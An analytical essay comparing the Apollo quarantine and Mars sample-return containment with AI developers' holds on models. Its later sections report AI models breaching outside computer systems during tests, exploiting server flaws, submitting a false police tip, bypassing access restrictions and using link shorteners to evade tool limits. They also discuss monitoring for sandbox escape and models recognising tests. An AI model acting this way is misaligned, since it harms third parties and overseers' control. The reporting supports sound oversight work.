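In 2023 the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot published a study of the Apollo quarantine in the journal Isis, based on archival records that included inspections and tests of the laboratory. Deccan Herald reports that he found glove boxes and autoclaves had repeatedly cracked, leaked or flooded, and that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after Apollo 11 returned. He concluded that if the mission had brought back microorganisms, "they would likely have escaped", as quoted in IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*.

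Degroot's count of 24 is much higher than the six workers reported in Carter and Apollo Explorer. Degroot may have included later exposures, or incidents left out of the older histories as too minor. The conclusion doesn't depend on the total, since the capsule had released its air before anyone reached Houston.

The press reported some of the failures at the time, so Degroot's further claim that they were "largely hidden from the public" needs some qualification. Time reported the four technicians and the ten alarms while the astronauts were still in quarantine. *NASA Quarantines Frondel After Accident* (1969) reported the Apollo 12 accident within days and mentioned that five workers had gone into quarantine during Apollo 11. The more serious concealment concerned what officials knew beforehand. Scientists had concluded that quarantine could at best slow the escape of lunar microbes until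 someone developed a countermeasure, yet NASA kept telling the public that it could protect the planet.

Carter, writing two decades earlier, judged that the laboratory "functioned well as a containment facility", although he thought it debatable whether it could have held dangerous organisms. Degroot's assessment is more convincing, because the barrier failed in rehearsal and again in use, and the fact that nothing dangerous was behind it is little reason to credit it.

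### Whether NASA's choices were reasonable

NASA's defenders can point out that hardly anyone expected to find life on the Moon. Even Carl Sagan, who had done much to publicise the danger, thought the chance extremely slim. Chris Kraft, NASA's director of flight operations, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". On this view, officials took as many precautions as the schedule allowed against an almost certainly imaginary danger, but refused to put three astronauts at risk for it.

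Mueller's figures show that this defence depends on how harmful a lunar organism would have been. The world had about 3.6 billion people in 1969. If the organism would have killed all of them, a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing one back means 3.6 expected deaths, more than the whole crew. If it would have killed one person in a thousand, the figure drops to 0.0036. Suppose lifting the sealed capsule carried a 1 in 100 chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.03 expected deaths. Lifting it would then have been worthwhile in the first case, provided it removed most of the danger, and a mistake in the second. Nobody knew how harmful a lunar organism would be, and Mueller's figures were themselves hardly reliable.

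So there was a reasonable case for opening the capsule at sea. NASA's failure to repair the autoclaves is harder to defend, because working autoclaves would not have endangered anyone. According to the passage IFLScience quotes, tests had revealed critical faults in them for almost a year, and federal officials had repeatedly warned that they needed fixing. There was not enough time to fix them before the astronauts arrived. NASA was trying to land by the end of the decade, as President Kennedy had promised, and Mueller had admitted to Congress that it should have recognised the need for a laboratory in 1961 instead of 1964. Vishniac complained that the committee could not stop Apollo's pace, and that NASA was using this momentum to brush aside its "inconvenient restraints". An AI developer with a fixed release date could also run out of time to fix known faults in its safeguards.

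One of NASA's written guidelines also held that "the preservation of human life should take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine". If an astronaut fell dangerously ill and the laboratory could not treat him, staff would take him to a hospital, even if they did not recognise the illness. The quarantine would therefore have ended in the case it was designed for, a dangerous and unknown illness. As Apollo Explorer observes, nobody seems to have contested this, which may show how small people thought the risk was. The rule makes sense for a heart attack, but with an unknown infection it would have protected one patient by exposing everyone else in the hospital, some of whom might also have died.

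Many of the people who ran the quarantine did not believe in it. The laboratory's first permanent manager considered it a waste of time and money, and the geologists were mainly interested in getting the lunar rocks. Containment depends on tedious work, such as replacing a torn glove instead of taping it, and people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to do that work well.

The astronauts' health was good evidence about the Moon but almost no evidence that the quarantine worked, because a leaking barrier and a sound one give the same result when there is nothing to contain. *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* quotes Degroot as writing that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". Despite the salt water in the suits, the committee was satisfied that no breach had occurred during the recovery of Apollo 11,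 and it then let the Apollo 12 crew make the same transfer in ordinary flight suits and respirators.

### When quarantine ended

NASA and its advisers used evidence about the Moon to decide when to end quarantine. In January 1970 the committee reviewed the first two landings and recommended ending crew quarantine but continuing to test samples. The Space Science Board agreed in general but wanted to keep crew quarantine for Apollo 13, which was due to land in the highlands instead of on the plains sampled so far. Apollo 13 never landed. According to Apollo Explorer, quarantine stayed in force for Apollo 14 because its crew was to bring back a deep core, which might differ from surface material.

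The only living things scientists found were Earth bacteria, inside a camera that the Apollo 12 crew had retrieved from Surveyor 3, an uncrewed lander. Scientists first thought the bacteria had survived on the Moon for almost three years, but they may have entered the camera during handling on Earth. NASA ended the quarantine in April 1971, after samples from three missions had shown no sign of life.

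## Containing, testing and releasing samples from Mars

Samples from Mars need more care than samples from the Moon, because Mars once had liquid water on its surface and may still have places where microbes could live. No mission has yet brought Martian samples back. Under COSPAR's rules for restricted Earth return, the mission team must seal all unsterilised Martian material in a container, land the container intact, and open it in a high-containment laboratory for testing. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) produced the most complete plan for this. NASA has since dropped that plan as too expensive, but a later mission will face most of the same difficulties.

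### From Mars to the Utah desert

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, drills cores of rock and seals them in tubes. *Black swans from Mars?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) describes how NASA and ESA planned to retrieve them. A lander would load about 30 tubes into a container the size of a basketball, a small rocket would carry the container into orbit around Mars, and an ESA spacecraft would catch it and bring it to Earth. Unlike the spacecraft, the container would have been on Mars and might have Martian dust on the outside.

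A perfectly sealed tube could still arrive with a live organism on its lid, so COSPAR requires the mission to "break the chain of contact". The team must sterilise or contain anything exposed to an unsterilised Martian particle before it returns to Earth. NASA planned to treat the dust with ultraviolet light. The journey may also help. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* reports that conditions in low orbit around Mars can inactivate microbes on outer surfaces and dust within a few Martian days. But researchers can run such tests only on Earth microbes, and ultraviolet light cannot reach a particle in the shadow of a bolt.

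Near Earth, the spacecraft would release a capsule that has a heat shield but no parachute, and the capsule would hit the ground at a military range in Utah. Technicians would bag it, put the bag in a case, sterilise the case and transport it in a vault to the laboratory. COSPAR's prohibition of a destructive impact is "absolute", but engineers can only make such an impact very unlikely. The European Science Foundation therefore expressed its own requirement as a one-in-a-million limit on the probability of release.

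Barry DiGregorio, who founded a group that opposes the mission, thinks the landing is its most dangerous moment and objects to the lack of a parachute. But parachutes can fail. In 2004 NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried particles from the Sun, crashed in Utah because the switches that should have released its parachute had been designed backwards. The design review, the verification tests and a final "Red Team" review had all missed the mistake. A capsule built to land without a parachute cannot fail in that way, but it must still withstand a hard landing. NASA considered a drop test in March 2022 a success, but a few successful drops provide very little evidence about a one-in-a-million failure.

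### A laboratory with two jobs

A laboratory for samples from Mars must protect the world from the samples and keep the samples free of contamination from Earth. *Final Report of the Mars Sample Return Science Planning Group 2 (MSPG2)* (2022), written for NASA and ESA, treats these as a joint requirement, but they call for opposite air pressures. A laboratory for dangerous germs is kept at low pressure, as the Apollo laboratory was. A laboratory for pristine space rocks is kept at high pressure, so that a leak pushes air out and keeps Earth microbes away from the rocks. Some designs put a high-pressure space for the samples inside a low-pressure outer layer, with a double-walled chamber of pure inert gas, such as argon, between them.

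Keeping the samples clean is also a safety measure, because staff who had already traced several apparent signs of life to contamination from their own gloves might be too quick to dismiss a real one. Scientists expect Martian rock to contain at most a few tens of parts per million of organic carbon, so even a trace of lubricant or a stray bacterium could dominate the results.

In its 2009 review of the rules for Mars samples, the National Research Council found that no existing laboratory did both jobs. It thought such a laboratory was feasible but wanted it fully operational at least two years before the samples arrived, a margin the Apollo laboratory did not have. It warned that new laboratories of the highest biosafety level had needed several years beyond their first two to become fully operational at that level.

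Some of the best instruments will not fit inside the containment facility. Ken Stedman, a biologist who co-chairs a NASA group on viruses, would want an electron microscope, which can be 20 feet tall and cost $20 million. The National Research Council therefore wanted secondary containers that could carry samples safely to other laboratories. Each trip adds a chance of a leak, and leaks happen even at experienced laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a King's College London study that counted 71 accidental or deliberate releases of infectious organisms between 1975 and 2016.

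### Leaving the samples in space

COSPAR's rule for abandoning wrongly classified samples also applies if the team thinks containment has been compromised on the way back to Earth. If the team cannot sterilise the samples, it must not bring them back.

The National Research Council's *Mars Sample Return* (1997) had proposed a stricter rule. If the team could not verify containment during the flight, it should sterilise the samples in space or leave them there. The 2009 committee called the demand for continuous checks on the seal "overly prescriptive". Mission planners had struggled to find a way to make these checks, and the committee thought the money might be better spent on extra seals.

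A simple example supports the committee. Suppose a seal leaks in 1 flight in 1,000 and a sensor catches nine in ten leaks, so that 1 flight in 10,000 has an undetected leak. If the mission instead has two seals and no sensor, and whatever breaks one seal also breaks the other 1 time in 100, both leak in 1 flight in 100,000. But without a sensor, the team would probably never learn of a leak, so it wouldn't know to abandon anything.

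A sensor could also give false alarms. If it did so on 1 flight in 100, only about one alarm in twelve would be real. After an alarm, officials who wanted their samples could fairly say that the seal was probably intact, that the rocks were probably lifeless, and that any life in them was probably harmless. They would also be defending a large investment, since the last estimate for the NASA-ESA mission was $11 billion. COSPAR cannot compel them to turn the spacecraft away, and its policy does not specify how strong the doubt must be. The Apollo regulators had more formal authority than COSPAR and were still unwilling to delay a landing.

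The rule is believable when a failure is obvious, as when a photograph shows an open lid, but much less so when a sensor reading is ambiguous. A space agency could make it more credible by publishing, before launch, which readings would require it to abandon the return. It could also fly the spacecraft on a path that misses Earth unless controllers send a command to aim it at Earth, so that returning the samples would take a deliberate decision. The agency cannot apply the rule once the capsule is falling towards Utah.

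Astronauts would make containment harder still, because no government is likely to leave a crew in space over a suspect seal. For crewed missions to Mars, COSPAR asks for a way to quarantine the crew during and after the flight. It accepts that people working on the surface cannot do everything inside closed systems, so they may well come into contact with Martian dust.

### Testing for unknown life

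The Apollo biologists tested lunar dust on animals and plants, and COSPAR still requires that an unsterilised sample be tested for life and biological hazard, or sterilised by a proven method, before anyone distributes any part of it. But COSPAR concedes in a note in its 2026 policy that universal hazard tests "might not be credible" until scientists have looked for evidence of life in the samples. If they found an organism, they could design better tests by studying which species it might infect and what it might compete with. Without one, a mouse that stayed healthy after exposure to a sample would be poor evidence that wheat or ocean plankton would be safe.

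The same note casts doubt on "proven sterilization processes". This is a problem because sterilisation is also COSPAR's fallback if containment fails. Enough heat would break down the large molecules that any carbon-based organism presumably needs, but it would also destroy much of what scientists want to study.

COSPAR's Sample Safety Assessment Framework, published in 2022, covers only whether scientists can rule out Martian life in the samples, not what that life would do on Earth. It starts from the hypothesis that the samples contain Martian life. If the evidence cannot overturn that hypothesis, the samples stay in containment for a "hold and review". The framework does not specify how sure scientists must be before they reject the hypothesis.

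A team convened by NASA and ESA turned these ideas into a protocol between September 2023 and August 2024. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, describe its three steps:

1. Measure how much the material varies within and between tubes, and calculate how many small portions to test.
2. Compare the organic molecules in those portions with what chemistry can produce without life.
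3. If something looks biological, establish whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or Earth.

Teece, Beaty and colleagues (2025) set out the second step in more detail in *The abiotic background as a central component*. Living things build themselves from a fairly small set of molecules, which they make in large amounts, whereas lifeless chemistry tends to produce a more varied mixture. An unusual concentration of a few molecules would therefore be a possible sign of life, even if Earth life did not use them. The method assumes that Martian life is based on carbon, but not that it has DNA.

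In the third step, decay helps distinguish ancient life from recent life. Long molecules break into fragments over time, so a sample that contained only fragments would suggest life that died long ago. To distinguish Martian life from contamination carried from Earth, scientists would compare the signal with a catalogue of microbes and chemicals from the spacecraft and its clean rooms. They could also sequence any long molecules directly. The team advised against copying the molecules first, as many DNA tests do, because copying can multiply trace contamination and works only on molecules like those of Earth life.

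The protocol has no definitive test for whether biological material from Mars is alive and able to reproduce, because McDonnell and colleagues could not identify one. Biologists cannot grow most Earth microbes in a laboratory, and they would know far less about what a Martian microbe needs. The protocol therefore treats any sign of recent Martian biology as a possible hazard.

| What the tests find | What happens to the samples |
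|---|---|
| Nothing that lifeless chemistry cannot explain | Release, if the remaining risk is below an agreed threshold |
| Ancient life and no sign of living organisms | Release may be possible, subject to the same threshold |
| Recent life that came from Earth | Perhaps no further hazard tests |
| Recent life that may be Martian | Hold and review, inside containment |
| A Martian organism that reproduces | Containment, unless an effective process sterilises the samples |

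### How sure is sure enough?

Tests for Martian life can produce false positives, which mistake signs of life from Earth for Martian life, and false negatives, which miss Martian life that is there. A false positive could delay the release of harmless samples and, according to COSPAR, lead to needlessly strict rules for later missions. Scientists who discover a false positive can still release the samples, but a false negative could let a living organism out of containment, and nobody may be able to recover it. Even rocks are hard to recover. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, NASA had lost 517 samples of extraterrestrial material by 2011, some to thieves, and eventually recovered little more than half.

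The protocol uses Bayesian statistics to combine its evidence, a method that revises an initial estimate of probability as results come in. Suppose scientists begin with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a tube contains living Martian organisms. Their tests would detect such organisms nine times in ten, but would also give a positive result for 5 percent of lifeless tubes. A negative result would lower the chance of life to about 1 in 10,000. A positive result would raise it to only about 2 percent, so about 98 percent of positive results would be false. This is why McDonnell and colleagues make ruling out contamination from Earth one of their top priorities.

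The priority on avoiding false positives could produce a false negative. The team acknowledges that life on Mars and Earth may share an origin or use very similar molecules, so a Martian microbe could be mistaken for contamination. The protocol guards against this to some extent by treating a sequence that matches no known Earth organism as potentially hazardous, but this would help less with a close match.

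Scientists can also miss organisms by testing the wrong part of a sample. The National Research Council warned in 2009 that organisms may be unevenly spread through a rock even at microscopic scales. If scientists divided a core into 100 equal pieces and tested five, even with a perfect test they would miss the organisms about 3 percent of the time if half the pieces contained them, and 95 percent of the time if only one did. They cannot test everything, because many tests use up the rock. At 10 to 25 grams a tube, 30 tubes would hold at most 750 grams, less than the Apollo biologists planned to use on their tests alone. The 2009 committee therefore wanted scientists to map each sample first with methods that leave it intact.

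How reassuring a clean result is also depends on how likely life seemed before testing. With the same imaginary tests, someone who began with a 1 in 10 chance of life would still put it above 1 in 100 after a clean result, while someone who began at 1 in a million would have been at a customary threshold for negligible risk before opening the tube. McDonnell and colleagues say that their approach makes such assumptions easier to see and update, but they describe the statistical model only briefly, citing unpublished work, and give no threshold for release. Until somebody chooses a starting estimate and a release threshold, the protocol can be used to organise the evidence but not to decide whether to release the samples. The 2009 committee wanted the release criteria fixed before the samples arrived, when nobody would yet have a result to defend.

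### The dispute over NASA's environmental review

People disagreed about the starting estimate long before a statistical model existed to use it. NASA had to study the mission's environmental effects and invite the public to comment. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the comments tended to oppose the mission. One commenter accused NASA and ESA of putting the curiosity of a few scientists above the safety of everyone else.

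NASA's review repeatedly stated that the surface of Mars was too hostile for life, which gave the impression that the samples were almost certainly harmless. Chester Everline, a systems engineer at JPL, wrote in to point out that this rested on a consensus among scientists, not direct evidence. Because people know almost nothing about how Martian material might affect life on Earth, he wrote, "we can neither rule it out nor completely protect our planet".

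Those who consider the danger negligible have two main arguments. One is that a Martian microbe would be poorly equipped to do harm. The 1997 National Research Council committee reasoned that infection depends on specific adaptations for getting past a host's defences, and that nothing on Mars would have favoured them. A newcomer also wouldn't easily displace Earth's microbes, which are long adapted to their surroundings. Even microbes engineered to digest particular substances usually fail outdoors because local ones outcompete them. Rocco Casagrande, a biosafety expert, thinks laboratories that study Earth's germs are far more dangerous. He accepts that people should examine very unlikely catastrophes, but says "there should be some evidence that it could happen".

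The other argument is that rocks from Mars have been landing on Earth for billions of years. David Paige, a scientist on the Perseverance mission, says he does not lie awake worrying about the samples. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* also argues that Martian microbes may already have arrived, but it supports keeping the rules for returned samples. That caution seems right because, as the 2009 committee noted, nobody knows whether a microbe could survive the trip inside a meteorite.

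The argument about infection is stronger, but it offers less reassurance about an organism that does no direct harm but crowds out another. The NASA-ESA team included that possibility in its definition of a biological hazard. Experiments have also weakened the assumption that radiation will have killed everything. Michael Daly and colleagues found that drying and freezing a hardy bacterium made it much better at surviving radiation, and they estimated that life like Earth's could last hundreds of millions of years if buried on Mars. Perseverance cannot dig deep enough to reach the places where most scientists would expect to find such life.

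DiGregorio wants scientists to examine the samples on a space station or a Moon base. This would add a barrier between the samples and Earth, and people could perhaps abandon the laboratory in an emergency. But COSPAR's policy treats the Moon, and stations orbiting it or Earth, as part of the same protected environment as Earth, so the laboratory would still need containment. NASA and many academic scientists also say that the best instruments are too big and use too much power to send. If the laboratory had a crew, they could carry contamination back to Earth when they returned.

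NASA's planetary protection officer, Nick Benardini, answered that the agency's risk assessments do cover unlikely events with severe consequences. He saw no major technical obstacle to building the laboratory and said that NASA now works closely with outside experts, unlike in the Apollo years. NASA has also described an assurance case for the return, which includes a biological safety case for the samples and a separate part for the containment.

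The best reply to Everline would be to keep the case for containment separate from the case that the samples are harmless. A mistake about Martian biology need not lead to a disaster if the case for containment assumes the samples are dangerous and still holds. But if engineers accept a weaker seal because biologists expect the samples to be lifeless, one mistaken consensus could undermine both cases.

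### Who will bring samples back first

NASA has no approved mission to collect Perseverance's sample tubes. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) says the agency ended its part of the joint programme in 2025 because of the cost, but *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026) says Congress ended it in January 2026. The Trump administration had asked for the cancellation in its 2026 budget request, and Congress then provided $110 million for future Mars missions without reserving any for returning samples.

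A NASA team will start looking for a cheaper way to return samples from Mars in January 2027 and is due to recommend one around the end of that year. *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026) reports that samples would not have arrived until 2040 under the old plan. Smith writes that the team will consider whether NASA can remove some of the constraints on the design. Containment is one of the constraints that make a sample return mission expensive, so there may be pressure to relax it.

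Before the cancellation, NASA and ESA both planned to keep unsterilised material contained until it met the criteria for release. In *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (2025), Whetsel (JPL), Levine and colleagues call this principle "assured containment" and describe it as central to both agencies' planning. They want it to apply until scientists better understand the chance that samples contain unidentified microbes.

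China is therefore likely to be the first to return samples from Mars. According to *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028* (David, 2026), the country was still on course in September 2026 to launch Tianwen-3 in 2028 and return its samples in 2031. Jing Peng, who represents China's space agency, and Kanyan Xu, of the China Academy of Space Technology, belong to the COSPAR panel that endorsed the 2026 policy, including its rules on containment and abandonment. The policy is voluntary, but in it COSPAR asks mission teams to share their planetary protection plans before launch, which for Tianwen-3 means by 2028. By the National Research Council's standard, China's receiving laboratory should be fully working by 2029.

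*A Proposal To Make Mars Sample Return A Collaborative NASA, ESA* (Cowing, 2026) presents the idea of a joint effort by the American, European and Chinese agencies. The 2009 committee wanted every partner in a mission to help write and review the protocols for containing and releasing its samples. A joint effort could extend that to all three agencies. Without one, China could release its samples under a different standard from the one NASA and ESA have been developing, and an organism that escaped could spread to other countries.

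## Holding back an AI model before wider use

Every sample from Mars will stay in containment until tests or sterilisation justify its release. AI developers follow no such general rule, but they do hold models back at various points between training and wide use. They may test a model in isolation, limit what their own staff do with it, wait before giving it certain kinds of work, give a few users access before the rest, or delay its training or release. The table gives an example of each.

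| Hold | Example | What would end it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the internet in October 2026 | Confirmation that safeguards and monitoring can stop unwanted actions | An automated monitor, which alerts a person |
| Limited internal use | OpenAI suspended staff access to its long-horizon model in 2026 | New safeguards that catch the earlier misbehaviour | A monitor that watches whole sequences of actions |
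| Waiting period | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | The end of the 14 days | Staff, and outside evaluators working inside the company |
| Staged access | OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes during 2019, smallest first | Little sign that people were misusing the smaller versions | Anyone who found a larger version online |
| Delayed training | Anthropic put off training its next model in November 2026 | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment | Staff and the same evaluators |
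| Delayed release | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models in November 2026 | Better filters against misuse | Customers and the public |

Developers can also give a small group of users access first and admit more if nothing goes wrong. The early users then find many of the problems. But developers usually pick people they trust, so a first month without problems is weak evidence about what criminals would do with the model.

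Even a general release can be reversed if the model runs on the developer's servers. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

### Breaches before release

Delaying a model's release protects the public only if the model cannot do harm before then. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this happened during cybersecurity tests before deployment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

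The models had instructions to carry out cyberattacks in what they were told was a simulation with no internet access. They ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes leaving them out as standard for such tests. This makes sense, because safeguards could hide what a model can do, but it exposed the outsiders whose systems Claude entered to a less restricted model than any customer would get.

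Anthropic took a long time to find all the breaches. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those tests in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. They found a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had happened about seven months earlier, in January. The discovery depended partly on METR's review.

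Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four breaches and nothing else as serious. There were too many transcripts for people to read, but Claude may have overlooked or excused behaviour that a differently trained reviewer would have questioned.

None of the four breaches required a model to defeat the isolation, because people had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later check of the company's recent evaluations of unreleased models. Where the company had used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It also found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none compromised an outside system. The set-up was often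 the weak point in the Apollo laboratory too.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further set of incidents, this time from its own staff's use of Claude as well as from evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
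- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company said the actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier breaches.

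Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which they marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip did little damage, but holding back a model is of little use against a fast-moving harm if the developer takes two months to learn of a breach.

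Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible. Models given impossible tasks sometimes try strategies that nobody wanted. This suggests the simple precaution of checking that a task can be done before giving it to a model with access to real websites. However, staff will not always know beforehand whether a task is possible, and a model that behaves well only on possible tasks is not very safe.

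Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations from the internet. It then suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop such behaviour. This condition is better than a fixed end date, but the suspension does not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the incidents happened.

Anthropic also now runs a program that monitors evaluations in progress for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could have stopped the January breach within moments. It might not stop a model with permission to browse the web from sending police a false tip, because filling in an online form is neither an escape nor unexpected access.

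Europa Press reports that OpenAI paused the training of one of its frontier models after its agents hacked US government websites and sent a large number of requests to a United Nations site.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next hold, which did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights.

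*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay does not affect the models that customers already use.

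Amodei announced two other holds in the same essay. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this wait an experiment.

The three holds protect against different risks. Delaying training gives the most complete protection, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. Pausing release keeps the public, including criminals, from using a finished model, but does not stop staff from using it or thieves from copying it. The 14-day wait restricts only one kind of work and is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

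In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but wants it to go slowly enough for people to steer it safely. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, in what Ortutay (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* as the largest stock market debut on record.

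### How much time the delays buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model estimates that a six-week delay to one company's training run would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when training starts in January it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

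The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, because it would apply to one model after another. In that case, the group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It expects a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, to delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These figures are all medians of very uncertain forecasts.

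Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026) had hoped for in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

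The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add a total delay of 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

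These critics are right that Anthropic's holds delay dangerous abilities only slightly. But Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve its security and alignment first, and the forecasts don't measure that benefit. If six weeks of work made its weights much harder to steal, that would matter far more than a two-day delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post likewise objected to treating the announcement as just a delay, since Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

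Amodei and his critics may both be right about the six weeks. A company can lose much of its lead over a rival while the world gains only a few days, because the rival keeps working.

### How a model differs from a rock

Unlike a rock in a glove box, an AI model can respond to what its keepers do. For example, when a tool's limit got in the way of a task, Claude used link-shortening services to get around it. It need not have had any wish to escape. A developer therefore has to consider how a capable system will react to each new barrier.

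A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Running an evaluation without internet access is safer for everyone outside, but it is less like real work, so the model may recognise the test more easily. Developers could reduce this problem by building realistic copies of websites. They would still have to reconnect the model at some point and see whether it behaved as it had in isolation.

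A second difference is that a contained model can do useful work, such as writing software, while a contained rock is useful only for study. A developer that holds back its best model loses whatever work the model would have done each day, and the people who want its help are often the ones responsible for holding it back.

Some of that lost work would have been safety research, so a strict hold might leave a developer less prepared for the next model. Anthropic's 14-day rule avoids this by forbidding the model's use only in capabilities research. But a model with unintended goals could do great damage by sabotaging safety research, so the exemption allows it into some of the most sensitive work. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a tool that speeds up experiments helps both kinds of research and an engineer could break the rule without meaning to.

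A third difference is that a model can be copied. When NASA lost samples of extraterrestrial material, it could find out by counting what was left. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to detect the data leaving or find other traces of the theft. Once someone has stolen a copy, holding back the original still inconveniences the developer but no longer keeps the model from whoever has the copy.

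Developers also have an advantage over biologists because they can stop a model in the middle of a task, save its exact state and rerun the same situation with one detail changed. Anthropic did this after the cybersecurity breaches. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, which might have excused its actions. So researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and gave it back to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

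That finding is valuable because it makes the excuse much less convincing. The same investigation also found, reassuringly, that the models kept to the exercises they had been set, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide what they had done or to coordinate with other agents. Nobody could have learned nearly as much from a microbe that had leaked out of the Apollo capsule. But a model might recognise a rerun as a test, and a rerun does not undo the original break-in.

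### What makes a hold more than a delay

NASA kept the Apollo 11 astronauts isolated for 21 days partly because an infection can take time to show, so waiting could itself reveal one. A model's weights do not change while they sit on a server, so holding a model back can reveal a danger only if people use the time to look for one.

Whoever holds back an AI model needs a question, a test that can answer it, and a result that would make them extend the hold. The Apollo quarantine had all three in principle. Doctors looked for signs of an unfamiliar infection, and officials could have extended the isolation if the doctors had found any.

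Anthropic's suspension of internet access comes closest to this. Anthropic can test whether its safeguards stop unwanted actions by staging such actions against imitation websites. If the safeguards stopped every one of 3,000 varied attempts, Anthropic could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attempts of those kinds. Enough misses would be a reason to keep evaluations offline. Anthropic could make the condition firmer by publishing, before it runs the test, the number of misses it would accept.

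The pause on general release could work in much the same way, because a developer can hire people to attack its misuse filters and count how often the attacks succeed. Whether the filters hold is a clear enough question to test, but filters that stop every hired attacker may still fail against more determined ones.

The 14-day wait is not tied to any result that would extend it. This makes sense if its only purpose is to slow things down, and Amodei compares waiting periods to the control rods that limit the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic could get more from the same two weeks by testing thousands of copies of the model at once and deciding beforehand which findings would keep the model out of capabilities research for longer.

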